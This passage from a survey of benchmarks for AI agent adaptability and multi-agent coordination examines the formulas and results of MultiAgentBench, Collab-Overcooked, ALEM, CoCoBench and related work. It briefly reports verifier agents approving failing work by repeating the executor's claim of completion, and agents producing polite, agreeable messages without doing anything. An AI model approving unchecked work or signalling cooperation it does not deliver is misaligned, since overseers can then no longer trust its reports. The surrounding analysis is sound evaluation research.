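Suppose booking an artist takes three calls in one version, and the next version adds a tool that does it in one. An agent that uses the new tool scores 1 for improvement discovery, while one that keeps using the old three calls scores 0.33, even though it still books the artist. Then the new tool is removed, and the shortest way to book the artist becomes four calls. An agent that now takes five calls scores 0.8 for degradation adaptation, and one that looks for the missing tool and gives up scores 0.

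The names of the two scores overstate what their formulas measure. Neither score compares the agent's route with the one it took before, and an agent that fails for an unrelated reason gets 0 for "discovery". The tools also stay the same throughout each run, so an agent with no memory of earlier versions has no earlier approach to change. The scores are most informative for agents that keep notes from one version to the next.

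The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex program, completed 42.27 percent of tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash completed 41.65 percent, and GPT-5.5 without Codex completed 31.74 percent. When the Codex system succeeded, its efficiency averaged 64 percent.

To find the cause, the researchers gave DeepSeek-V3.2 progressively more help. Success and efficiency rose when it was given only the relevant tools from the current version. Adding the shortest route brought no further improvement. As with the web agents that received human plans, supplying the steps was not enough to ensure success.

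Turning an agent's past runs into written instructions didn't reliably solve the problem. Qiao and colleagues tested four methods of doing this, and all four raised success in the first version. In the third, two of them scored 0 for degradation adaptation, while the same model without the instructions scored 11 percent. An average of exactly 0 suggests that few tasks had become longer at that point, so this result is tentative.

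The researchers' own system, STEWARD, deactivates an instruction when the tools it depends on disappear and restores it if they return. It completed 39.04 percent of tasks on average, compared with 36.36 percent for the best of the four methods. Its degradation adaptation rate was about 5 points higher than that of the strongest alternative in each version, and its improvement discovery rate about 4 points higher.

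Success on Δτ-Bench requires the agent to make all the necessary changes to a database, but extra changes don't count as failure. An agent that books the right artist and then a second one by mistake is less efficient but still succeeds.

A small change to a tool's description can mislead an agent. In one example from *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which alters tools on 123 real servers, an agent's train-ticket search originally covered every train between two cities. Once the description included an instruction to look up station codes first, the agent searched only between two particular stations and missed the other trains.

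## MultiAgentBench: scoring coordination by milestones and judges

The tests described so far mostly involve one agent at a time. *MultiAgentBench*, which a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign released in March 2025, puts several agents on the same task and scores what they produce separately from how they coordinate. One language model records which agents helped reach each milestone, and judges grade the agents' messages and plans. Teams get lower milestone scores for dividing up their work, and the judges' scores often don't match how well the team did.

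### Scenarios and team structures

| Scenario | What the agents do | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Write a research proposal that answers five set questions | Judge's rating of innovation, safety and feasibility |
| Minecraft | Build a structure from a written description | Share of blocks with the right type, place and direction |
| Database | Find out why a database is slow | Share of cases in which one of two guesses is right |
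| Coding | Write a program | Rating for following instructions, running, consistency and quality |
| Bargaining | Negotiate over a product, with two buyers and two sellers | Judge's rating of strategy, progress and interaction |
| Werewolf | Play as villagers who must find the werewolves among them | Average of daily goals completed and games won |

All the agents share a goal in the first four scenarios, but some work against each other in the last two. The werewolves always run on GPT-4o, and the scores cover only the villagers.

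The agents can work in four structures. In a star, one planner hands out tasks and collects results. A tree adds planners below the top one. In a graph, agents talk to each other directly, and in a chain, each agent passes its decision to the next.

A central planner can also plan in four ways: from a plain instruction, by reasoning step by step, through group discussion, or by "cognitive self-evolving planning". In the last, the planner records each task's expected result, compares it with the actual result, and uses the comparison in the next round.

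### The formulas

A milestone is an intermediate goal. In the research scenario, a language model reads a summary of each round and decides whether the team has produced its five answers or significantly improved them. If so, it lists the agents that contributed. Let $M$ be the number of milestones, $N$ the number of agents, and $n_j$ the number of milestones to which agent $j$ contributed. The individual and team scores are

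$$\text{KPI}_j = \frac{n_j}{M} \qquad\qquad \text{KPI}_{\text{team}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\text{KPI}_j = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N} n_j$$

KPI stands for "key performance indicator". Suppose a task has ten milestones, and three agents contribute to six, four and two of them. Their individual scores are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the team score is the average, 0.4.

The coordination score comes from two other judgments, each from 1 to 5. For the communication score $C$, a judge reads the agents' messages, roles, relationships and results. It considers whether the messages were clear, suited the agents' roles and relationships, and helped the task along. For the planning score $P$, a judge reads the planning records and considers whether tasks and roles were clear, the workload was sensible and the plans led to progress. Then

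$$\text{coordination} = \frac{C + P}{2}$$

The published tables multiply this score by 20. A team with 4 for communication and 3 for planning averages 3.5, which appears as 70 in the tables. Milestones don't count toward this score because the researchers class them as a measure of task completion.

If the agents send no messages, $C$ is 0 and the team can't score above 2.5 out of 5, even if its plan was so clear that nobody had to ask anything.

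### Why dividing the work lowers the team score

In the example above, the team score of 0.4 doesn't reveal how much the team got done. The three agents have twelve contributions between them. They may have reached all ten milestones, mostly working alone, or only six, with the second and third agents helping on milestones that the first agent also worked on. Writing $R$ for the number of milestones reached and $\bar{k}$ for the average number of contributors to each, the formula becomes

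$$\text{KPI}_{\text{team}} = \frac{R}{M}\cdot\frac{\bar{k}}{N}$$

The first factor is progress, and the second is the share of the team that worked on each milestone. If exactly one agent contributes to each milestone and the team reaches all of them, the score is $1/N$. Here are three invented teams of three agents with ten milestones each:

| Team | Milestones reached | Contributors to each | Team score |
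|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the work and finishes | 10 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Does everything together and finishes | 10 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Does everything together and stops early | 4 | 3 | 0.40 |

The first team finished without duplicating effort, yet it scores below the third team, which reached fewer than half the milestones. A high second factor is a good sign when joint work is necessary, but it raises the score even when joint work isn't.

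The number of agents also affects the score directly. MultiAgentBench tested teams of one, three, five and seven agents in its research scenario and found that the team score fell as teams grew, while the task score rose gradually. It attributes the drop in team score to the greater complexity of collaboration. But if only one agent contributes to each milestone, the formula alone would lower the maximum score from 1 for a single agent to 0.33, 0.20 and 0.14 for teams of three, five and seven. The milestone detector is also instructed to list only the top two or three contributors, so a team of seven could score at most 3/7, or 0.43, even if all seven agents had contributed to every milestone.

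Coordination scores rose sharply from one agent to three. Some of that increase probably also comes from the scoring method, since a lone agent has no one to message and so gets a communication score of 0.

It is also unclear whether $M$ counts the milestones planned or only those reached. Research runs have no fixed list of milestones, only a yes-or-no decision after each round. If $M$ counts only milestones reached, the first factor is always 1 and the score measures only participation. If it counts rounds, a team that immediately writes an excellent proposal and can't improve it scores lower than one that starts badly and improves every time. Reporting the share of milestones reached separately from the number of contributors would avoid most of these problems.

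### Results from 2025

The main experiment used the graph structure and five models, all now old. Each cell shows the task score, then the coordination score. The last column gives unweighted averages.

| | Research | Minecraft | Database | Coding | Bargaining | Werewolf | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.1 / 52.0 | 33.6 / 61.5 | 45.0 / 43.2 | 65.1 / 66.3 | 74.5 / 74.2 | 14.1 / 60.1 | 52.7 / 59.6 |
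| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8 / 49.5 | 0.2 / 75.0 | 53.0 / 37.7 | 62.1 / 67.2 | 72.1 / 71.5 | 19.8 / 60.6 | 48.0 / 60.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.0 / 72.0 | 9.2 / 69.0 | 28.5 / 40.0 | 56.6 / 74.4 | 73.2 / 69.6 | 36.3 / 76.3 | 47.3 / 66.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 / 52.4 | 6.1 / 54.4 | 34.0 / 40.0 | 59.9 / 67.2 | 72.8 / 73.4 | 12.6 / 60.0 | 44.4 / 57.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.2 / 55.9 | 5.1 / 63.6 | 45.0 / 60.9 | 55.5 / 76.2 | 71.7 / 72.0 | 15.7 / 75.9 | 43.9 / 67.4 |

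GPT-4o mini had the highest average task score, mainly because of its Minecraft score. The researchers conclude that a model's own ability matters more for success than coordination does.

MultiAgentBench compares team structures only in the research scenario. The graph had the best task score and used the fewest tokens, with the star close behind on task score. The tree used many tokens and had the lowest task and coordination scores. Among the planning methods, self-evolving planning had the best coordination score and nearly the best task score, while group discussion was worst on every measure. The researchers suggest that group discussion did badly because too many agents took part in planning.

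*MultiAgentBench* also reports that self-evolving planning raised milestone achievement by 3 percent. If this refers to the team score, the gain could mean that agents reached more milestones or only that more agents worked on each one. It is also small enough to be chance. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared set-ups that should have performed equally on a customer-service benchmark and found differences in success ranging from −3 to +18 percentage points. Seven of ten recently published methods for coordinating agents reported gains within that range. The amount of chance variation will differ for milestone scores on research proposals, but a 3 percent gain needs repeated runs before anyone relies on it.

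### When coordination and task scores disagree

The researchers call the coordination score a good indicator of the task score because one model leads on both in three scenarios. Their table shows this in only two, bargaining and Werewolf. In coding, ranking the models by coordination exactly reverses their ranking by task score (the two scores of 67.2 differ in the second decimal place). GPT-3.5 Turbo has the highest average coordination score and the lowest average task score. Five models are too few to establish a negative relation, but there is little reason in the table to expect a positive one.

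In the most extreme case, Llama 3.1 70B's agents placed almost no blocks correctly in Minecraft, yet they had the highest coordination score of the five models in that scenario. The researchers traced the failure to tool calls. Fewer than half of the model's calls could run, compared with around 80 percent or more for the other models. The judges were also instructed to consider whether communication and planning advanced the task, which they hardly did here. Even if the agents coordinated well and only lacked the skill to build, a score of 75, or 3.75 out of 5, is hard to reconcile with those instructions.

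The database scores are less informative. Each case has one of five possible causes, and the agents may name two, so random guessing would be right 40 percent of the time. Two of the five models did worse than that, and none did much better. Disagreement between the database and coordination scores may therefore be weak evidence about coordination.

Werewolf has the clearest examples of coordination affecting the result. In one game, the Seer, a villager who can check one player's identity each night, found a werewolf on the first night but told nobody, for fear of becoming a target. The Witch had a potion that could have saved the Seer but kept it for later. The Seer died and the villagers lost, even though the Seer, the Witch and the werewolves all ran on GPT-4o. In another game, villagers running on Llama 3.3 70B lost their Guard on the first night but won because the Witch and the Seer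 revealed their roles and shared what they knew.

The judges' scores only partly reflected such differences. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost equal coordination scores in Werewolf, 76.3 and 75.9, but Llama's villagers won 35 percent of full games and GPT-3.5's won 9 percent.

### How the judges compare with people

The researchers checked the judged scores against human ratings in Werewolf only. Six annotators rated 60 games, two to a game, using the judge's instructions and the same records of play. The average scores out of 5 were:

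| | Communication: people | Communication: judge | Planning: people | Planning: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.94 | 3.89 | 3.44 | 3.89 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.75 | 4.00 | 3.44 | 3.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.61 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.19 | 3.12 | 3.19 | 3.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.62 | 3.00 | 3.06 | 3.00 |

MultiAgentBench reports that the human and machine scores for communication differ by at most 0.38, but the gap for GPT-4o mini is 0.61. It also mentions calculating correlations between the human and machine scores but doesn't give the results. Across the five averages in the table, the correlation is 0.72 for communication and 0.81 for planning. With only five points, these correlations are very uncertain, and they don't show whether the judge and the annotators agreed about individual games.

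The judge's averages of exactly 3.00 are suspicious. The judge seems to have given some models a 3 in nearly every game. People rated GPT-4o mini's communication a full point higher than Llama 3.1 8B's, but the judge gave both models 3.00. Both models' Werewolf coordination scores in the main results are also almost exactly 60, which is a 3 out of 5.

### Polite messages without progress

A judge that reads messages may overrate coordination because agents can easily produce text that looks cooperative. Most of the communication criteria concern whether messages are clear and fit the agents' roles and relationships. An agent can meet these criteria by thanking its partner, agreeing with the plan and offering to help, even if it then does nothing.

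The researchers include such a case from Minecraft. Two agents need sandstone, and one remembers that there is some in a chest. They then take turns suggesting, in nearly identical words, that they go to the chest together. Later, two agents repeatedly tell each other that they can help design auxiliary blocks, but neither designs any. The agents send no messages in the remaining 15 rounds. The researchers present this as bad communication but don't give the judge's score, so the example illustrates the risk but doesn't show that the judge was misled.

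Even people can find such exchanges hard to grade. Another printed conversation, about methods for compressing large tables of data, has a caption that describes the agents' views as insightful, while the text above it describes the exchange as repetitive and unproductive. This may be an editing mistake, but both descriptions are defensible because the agents propose a specific idea and then mostly restate it.

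The human ratings are evidence against a general bias in the judge. Averaged over the five models, the judge gave communication 3.40 and the annotators gave it 3.42. For planning, the averages were 3.33 and 3.29. However, the annotators read the same text under the same instructions, so fluent messages could have raised their scores too.

Evidence from other settings is more worrying. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave a planner, an executor and a verifier separate permissions, so that no single agent could read the full requirements, do the work and approve it. When verifiers gave a verdict on work that failed a fixed automatic check, they approved it 49.4 percent of the time. Counting missing verdicts as rejections lowers this to 22.3 percent. Some verifiers simply repeated the executor's claim that it had finished.

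Kim and colleagues warn that the same weakness could inflate the coordination score in *MultiAgentBench*. Their argument applies more directly to the benchmark's milestone detector, which also has to determine whether the agents achieved something. A verifier that wrongly approves code differs from a judge that overrates a conversation, but in both cases a model may accept an agent's claims of progress without checking them.

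In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026) had agents rate their partners' skill and cooperativeness. GPT-4o mini's ratings were mostly positive and varied little, while Qwen3-8B's used the whole scale. In coding, however, both models' ratings were similarly objective, probably because error messages left less room for interpretation. This suggests judges would do better with records of what the agents' actions achieved than with messages alone. None of these studies tested the effect of politeness directly, for example by adding friendly filler to a conversation while leaving the agents' actions unchanged.

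### Later uses and alternatives

Abdurahman and colleagues also used four of the benchmark's scenarios to test whether such ratings improve teamwork. They added the ratings to each agent's instructions and told it to use them to coordinate better. Coordination scores mostly rose, but task scores did not always follow:

| Qwen3-8B agents | Source of ratings | Coordination | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
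| Coding, tree | Qwen3-8B | 60.4 → 66.3 | 45.8 → 53.0 |
| Research | Qwen3-8B | 70.6 → 78.4 | 62.8 → 70.0 |
| Coding, graph | Qwen3-8B | 74.3 → 86.5 | 57.4 → 56.8 |
| Bargaining | GPT-4o mini | 75.0 → 88.8 | 59.1 → 55.7 |

In the last two rows, the agents may have coordinated better on something that didn't affect the result, or they may just have sounded more cooperative. The study also counts an 8 percent rise in contributors per milestone in bargaining as an improvement, but as with the team score, more contributors can mean either useful cooperation or duplicated work.

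Others have kept the scenarios but reported only task results. *UniACE* (2026) reuses four of them and gives a single task completion score. In *MASEval*, Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) ran the research and bargaining scenarios with GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 in three software frameworks. Bargaining scores ranged from 75.6 to 93.6. Research completion rates ranged from 92 to 100 percent, which leaves little room to tell systems apart. Comparing these figures with the 2025 results is risky because, according to its documentation, MASEval's version of *MultiAgentBench* is based on a bug-fixed copy of the original code and its results have not yet been checked against the original. The documentation also states that the communication score works only if the developer's software logs the agents' messages in the expected form.

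One alternative is to let the agents organise themselves and score the team's results. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MAC-Bench*, criticise benchmarks that test only a few predefined patterns of collaboration. Their 48 business and software tasks have interdependent parts and no assigned roles, and programs check the final files and records. Partial progress counts equally whether one agent or five produced it, so teams are not penalised for dividing the work.

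The tasks are so hard that no system completed more than three of the 48, and a single agent running on DeepSeek-Flash completed three. With the same model, the best team made slightly more partial progress than the single agent (23.9 against 21.9 percent), while the other three teams stayed below 8 percent. These scores show whether a team does better than a single agent, but not why a team fails.

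Kim and colleagues get closer to the cause by withholding information. They compare a team with a single agent that has the full requirements ("solo") and a single agent that doesn't ("restricted"). With $S$ for the average score of each,

$$\text{teamwork necessity index} = \frac{S_{\text{team}} - S_{\text{restricted}}}{\max(0.05,\; S_{\text{solo}} - S_{\text{restricted}})}$$

If the solo agent scores 0.8, the restricted agent 0.4 and the team 0.6, the index is 0.5, meaning the team recovered half of the score lost to missing information. Despite its name, the index measures how well the team did, not whether the task needed a team.

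They also traced how information passed from planners to executors on 15 tasks. The planners' messages contained on average 79 percent of the key terms in the requirements, but only 24 percent appeared in the executors' tool calls and the results. An executor can follow a requirement without repeating its wording, so the second figure is a lower limit. Even so, it measures whether a message affected the work, unlike a grade for clear and courteous communication.

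## Cooperative games: separating coordination from individual skill

A program records every move in a cooperative game, so a team can't raise its score with polite messages, as it might with a judge. Researchers can also control how much the agents depend on each other. But a team may still lose because its members cook or navigate badly, not because they coordinate badly. The games below are different attempts to separate coordination from individual skill, and none fully succeeds.

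### Collab-Overcooked: asking for help and giving it

*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds on a cooking game that researchers often use to study teamwork. Two agents, Alice and Bob, work in separate halves of a kitchen and can pass items only across a shared counter. Alice has the ingredients, dishes, chopping board and blender, while Bob has the pot, the oven and the place to deliver finished food. Only one of them knows the recipe, so they also have to talk.

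There are 30 recipes at six levels of difficulty, and harder recipes need more joint actions. The researchers wrote out the action sequences that complete each recipe and compare each agent's actions with them. Let $m$ be the number of steps in an agent's reference sequence and $n$ the number of actions it took. Let $d$ be the number of reference steps, counted from the first, that the agent completed in order. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent's trajectory efficiency is

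$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,d}{m+\beta^2 n}$$

If a recipe has several reference sequences, the best match counts. Averaging the two agents' scores gives the team's *progress completeness*.

Suppose Alice's part is to pick up an apple, put it on the board, cut it, pick up the slices and place them on the counter. She scores 1 for doing exactly that, 0.84 if she adds two needless actions, and 0.56 if she stops after two steps. If she does everything except the cutting, she scores 0.44, because the formula gives no credit for steps after a missing one, a rule that is harsh but sensible for a recipe.

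The same formula grades requests. An agent asks for help by naming the exact actions it wants, such as fetching an apple and putting it on the counter. A request is correct if those actions would raise the partner's efficiency, and a response is correct if the partner's actions do raise it. For a recipe that requires $N$ collaborations,

$$\text{initiating} = \frac{\text{correct requests}}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{responding} = \frac{\text{correct responses}}{N}$$

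If Bob needs four things from Alice, asks correctly for three and gets two, the scores are 0.75 and 0.5.

The table shows results for two of the stronger models, both now old. Each cell gives the percentage of dishes completed, then progress completeness out of 100.

| Level | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 / 86 | 88 / 78 |
| 2 | 86 / 85 | 76 / 72 |
| 3 | 68 / 77 | 56 / 67 |
| 4 | 34 / 44 | 22 / 50 |
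| 5 | 2 / 29 | 4 / 30 |
| 6 | 4 / 22 | 6 / 33 |

Ten people who played the same game did almost perfectly at every level. At level 4, GPT-4o completed more dishes but DeepSeek-V3 made more progress on average, so the progress score adds information about failed runs.

Most of the larger models were better at responding than at initiating, which Sun and colleagues call the main bottleneck. Their follow-up suggests that coordination is only part of the problem. They tested four models on successive joint actions in level 3 recipes. All four did well on the first action and worse on later ones, even when the recipe spelled out each action. When the researchers moved a later action to the start of the recipe, the models handled it much better.

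The models could evidently make the request but lost track of where they were in the recipe. A cook working alone also has to keep track, so a low initiating score may reflect poor individual planning. *The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents* reports that the design of the software around the model can also significantly change results on this benchmark.

### Kitchens where one cook is enough

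Neither agent can finish a dish alone in Collab-Overcooked, so every completed dish involves some cooperation. *Beyond Task Success*, the 2026 extension of the benchmark, includes kitchens where either agent could finish a dish alone, so a completed dish there may involve no cooperation.

The extension therefore checks the record of each run for how efficiently the agents worked together. It looks for redundant actions, such as both agents fetching the same onion, and checks how promptly an agent acts on its partner's request. It also checks whether messages were useful. The message "I'll get the plate" is useful if the partner then does something else, but not if both agents go for the plate.

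The researchers tested how well agents coordinate with a new partner by pairing models from three families and swapping their roles. The results depended strongly on which model took which role, so a coordination score from a team of identical agents may not apply to a mixed team. Theory-of-mind prompting, which asks agents to reason about what their partner knows and intends, improved some measures but didn't reliably prevent redundant actions or unanswered requests.

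A simpler way to score an open kitchen is to count dishes. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives both agents the full recipe and access to every station, and removes the action for asking a partner for help. Every method it tested delivered a dish in almost every run, so it reports the number of dishes delivered in 50 steps. The count rewards agents for staying out of each other's way, since only one can use a station at a time, but it also rewards each agent for cooking faster.

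*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) measures cooperation more directly by counting how often one player's action makes another player's later action possible. If one player puts an onion on the counter and the other puts it in the pot, that counts as a *constructive interdependence*, provided the onion ends up in a soup. Passing the onion back and forth doesn't count.

The study tested four game-playing agents, none of them language models, with human partners. The number of constructive interdependencies correlated strongly with reward where the players had to cooperate ($r = 0.81$), but only weakly where either could work alone ($r = 0.19$). The strong correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because every soup in the kitchen that required cooperation involves a handover, so more soups almost automatically mean more handovers. The weak correlation supports the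 argument that reward alone is a poor measure of cooperation when cooperation is optional.

More cooperation doesn't always bring a higher reward, though. When two kinds of agent each played with a copy of themselves in the optional kitchen, both pairs earned a reward of 120, even though one averaged 10.2 constructive interdependencies and the other 1.8. Like the number of contributors per milestone in *MultiAgentBench*, the number of interdependencies doesn't measure whether joint work was worthwhile.

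An agent's response to an offer of help is more revealing. The agents failed to complete 70 to 98 percent of the handovers that people started in the kitchen where cooperation was optional, and 37 to 41 percent in the kitchen where it was necessary.

### ALEM: separate points for basic progress and coordination

In Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, the game is ALEM, a survival game in which teams of three explore, gather materials, make tools, trade and fight. Some achievements reward basic progress. Others require several agents to act on the same target at once, or one agent to finish what another started within a short time. Achievements earn points once per run, whichever agent unlocks them. The two scores are

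$$\text{Base\%} = 100\cdot\frac{\text{reward from basic achievements}}{\text{maximum for basic achievements}}$$

$$\text{Coord\%} = 100\cdot\frac{\text{reward from coordination achievements}}{\text{maximum for coordination achievements}}$$

The total score is all the reward earned divided by all the reward available. The published figures imply that basic achievements account for about 57 percent of the available reward.

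The researchers tested 13 language models, each in a team with two copies of itself. Total scores ranged from 0.8 to 18.1 percent on the easy setting and from 0.9 to 15.4 percent on the hard one. The table shows some of the results on the hard setting.

| | Base% | Coord% | Total% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team (one session) | 24.4 | 18.9 | 22.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
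| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 4.7 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Average of the 13 models | 5.6 | 6.9 | 6.2 |

Ten of the 13 models had a higher coordination score than basic score in this setting. The exceptions were GPT-5.4, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.6 27B. Tessera and colleagues cite Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5 122B as evidence that agents can coordinate even when their general competence is limited.

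That comparison is weaker than it seems because each score has its own maximum. If many coordination points are easy to earn early in the game, almost any team will look better at coordination than at basic progress. A hand-written program with complete information about the game scored 17.0 for coordination and 7.3 for basic progress, which fits this explanation. Comparing teams on the same score is safer. GPT-5.4 came second on basic progress but tied for tenth on coordination, and those rankings don't depend on how the two maximums compare.

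The human team was three of the researchers, who played one session on the easy setting and one on the hard. In the hard session they completed 455 of a possible 10,000 steps within the two-hour limit, so they would probably have scored higher with more time. They also knew the game unusually well. Their lead over Gemini was mostly in basic progress; their coordination score of 18.9 lies within Gemini's margin of error, 13.5 to 21.5.

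The best evidence that ALEM's coordination score measures something distinct comes from stopping the agents from sending messages. Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3, while its basic score fell only from 13.8 to 11.6. Gemma 4 31B's coordination score fell from 8.8 to 3.8, and its basic score rose slightly. If both scores mainly reflected general ability, they should have fallen together, as they did when the researchers reduced or turned off the models' reasoning.

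Mixed teams give similar evidence. All six combinations of different models coordinated worse than the average of those models' own teams, by a mean of 3.3 points, but five of the six made more basic progress.

The coordination score still depends on individual skill, because agents have to gather materials, make the right tools and find the site before they can build together. A team that never reaches the site has no chance to show whether it can coordinate there. Gemini earned 7 percent of the available construction reward, and no other language model earned more than 2 percent.

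Most of the models may also be too weak for the harder tests of coordination to matter. Harder settings require more agents at some sites and allow less time for handovers. The total score of agents trained specifically on ALEM fell from 21.4 percent on the easy setting to 15.3 percent on the hard one, but the language models' average stayed at about 6 percent. The language models seem to earn most of their points from tasks that the difficulty setting hardly affects.

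### CoCoBench: a different score for each kind of coordination

Even a good coordination score can hide which part of teamwork went wrong. *CoCoBench* therefore designs each of its 897 simulated household tasks around one kind of coordination, and reports a score for it next to task success. A program calculates the scores from the record of the run:

| Kind of coordination | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
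| Allocating tasks | Put several items away in different places | Reference time ÷ team's time, at most 1 |
| Ordering steps | Close a cabinet only after everything is inside | Share of relevant actions without an ordering error, halved if the run includes a forbidden action or an unmet precondition |
| Sharing a tool | Slice several foods with one knife | Share of attempts to use the tool without a collision × (reference time ÷ steps taken, at most 1) |
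| Handing over | Pass items across a table | 1 − (overflows + waits at an empty table) ÷ successful handovers, at least 0 |

For example, if agents try to take the knife five times, collide once, and need 25 steps where the reference needs 20, they score $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$.

The benchmark tested 11 models. Each cell below gives the percentage of tasks completed, then the coordination score.

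| | GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Cosmos3-Nano-16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocating | 57.3 / 0.63 | 38.1 / 0.50 | 89.4 / 0.48 | 95.0 / 0.91 | 79.8 / 0.89 |
| Ordering | 90.2 / 0.96 | 94.7 / 1.00 | 47.1 / 0.71 | 4.9 / 0.45 | 37.8 / 0.64 |
| Sharing | 96.5 / 1.00 | 93.9 / 0.99 | 75.7 / 0.93 | 1.3 / 0.73 | 1.7 / 0.86 |
| Handing over | 94.2 / 0.99 | 85.7 / 0.99 | 40.6 / 0.70 | 0.0 / 0.18 | 0.9 / 0.44 |

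Separate scores are useful here. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 89 percent of the allocation tasks, but its score of 0.48 means it typically took about twice as long as the reference. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, was the best at allocating tasks but close to the worst at everything else.

Coordination scores on the tool-sharing tasks can mislead when read without success rates. Cosmos3-Nano-16B completed only 1.7 percent of these tasks but scored 0.86 for coordination. Its agents rarely collided over the knife, but they rarely finished slicing the food. The formula would even give a perfect score to a team that took the knife once without a collision and then ended the run. *CoCoBench* warns that a high coordination score doesn't imply success and that readers should consider it alongside the success rate.

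Success can also hide bad coordination. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 63.1 percent of tasks but followed the rules in only 47.2 percent of runs. At least 15.9 percent of its runs therefore reached the goal while breaking a rule.

A bigger problem is that in the main results, a single model sees what every agent sees and chooses all their actions. This measures how well one model plans for a team, which is closer to plan quality than to coordination between agents. The benchmark also ran four of the models with a separate decision-maker for each agent, on 240 of the tasks:

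| Who decides | Tasks completed | Coordination score |
|---|---|---|
| One model for the whole team | 48.0% | 0.69 |
| Each agent, with messages | 39.6% | 0.65 |
| Each agent, without messages | 36.7% | 0.63 |

The gap between the first row and the other two is better evidence about coordination than the main table, because the tasks and models stay the same and only the division of information and decisions changes. Allowing messages closed about a quarter of the gap in success.

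### When a partner changes jobs

Adaptability and coordination, treated separately so far, overlap when another agent's behaviour changes during a run. If a partner who was chopping vegetables starts washing dishes, an agent that keeps walking to the sink has failed both to adapt and to coordinate.

Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, built an agent for this situation. It keeps a probability for each job its partner might be doing and updates it after seeing what the partner does. For one observed action $a$, in simplified notation, the new probability of job $j$ is

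$$b_{\text{new}}(j) = \frac{b_{\text{old}}(j)\;P(a \mid j)}{\sum_k b_{\text{old}}(k)\;P(a \mid k)}$$

Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its partner is chopping and a 20 percent chance that it is washing. The partner then steps toward the sink. A partner who is chopping would take that step 5 percent of the time, and one who is washing would take it 60 percent of the time. The agent's estimate that its partner is washing therefore rises from 20 to 75 percent.

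The agent drops its current job and replans if the partner's behaviour was very unlikely under the old estimate. To avoid reacting to noise, it does so only if that estimate was stable and confident and it hasn't replanned very recently.

Goel and colleagues compared the new agent with ProAgent, an earlier agent that also uses a language model. In an open kitchen, both identified their partner's job correctly nearly 80 percent of the time. But even when ProAgent identified the job correctly, it chose or continued an unsuitable job in 41 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for the new agent. After a surprise, the new agent switched to a job that complemented its partner's within three steps 66 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for ProAgent. These scores could count as measures of either adaptability or coordination, and they depend on the researchers' judgment of which jobs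 go well together.

The researchers then kept the same agent but changed what made it replan. One version replanned every ten steps, another whenever the partner finished a job or picked up a relevant item, and a third whenever an LLM judge recommended it. The table covers four of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner. Each cell gives the average reward, then the number of replans per episode.

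| Kitchen and partner's preferred jobs | Surprise | Every ten steps | Partner events | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, plating and washing | 1533 / 2.0 | 1490 / 43.0 | 1510 / 169.0 | 1480 / 119.0 |
| Open, chopping and filling pots | 337 / 1.8 | 515 / 15.0 | 304 / 50.4 | 403 / 34.0 |
| Ring-shaped, fetching ingredients | 506 / 9.3 | 416 / 52.8 | 455 / 110.9 | 558 / 103.3 |
| Divided, plating and washing | 14 / 0.5 | 12 / 78.0 | 16 / 8.0 | 11 / 92.0 |

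In the first row, the agent earned about the same reward whether it replanned 2 or 169 times. The small differences in reward are not meaningful, since the standard deviation for the surprise-driven version was 410.

Counting replans therefore doesn't measure adaptability. An agent that replans often may keep interrupting useful work, but replanning less isn't reliably better. In the divided kitchen, the surprise-driven agent replanned only once every two episodes and achieved almost nothing. In the second row, replanning every ten steps earned the highest reward. A useful score has to reflect whether the agent changed its plan when it needed to and whether the new plan suited the situation.

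The number of replans still affects cost, because each one calls the language model again. An agent that earns the same reward with 2 replans as another does with 169 is cheaper to run, but this shows only that it is more efficient.

### Do the results carry over to office and software work?

The kinds of failure found in games probably carry over to real work better than the model rankings do. Games are easy to score because their rules give agents a short list of actions, often let them see what their partner is doing, and set tasks with known solutions. In an office, two people can disagree about what the task is, and a colleague's half-finished work may be invisible until it causes trouble.

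Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested whether models' behaviour in cooperative games predicts how well they perform in teams. They had 41 downloadable models play six behavioural-economics games about sharing resources and contributing to a group. Teams running on the same models then analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. An LLM judge scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

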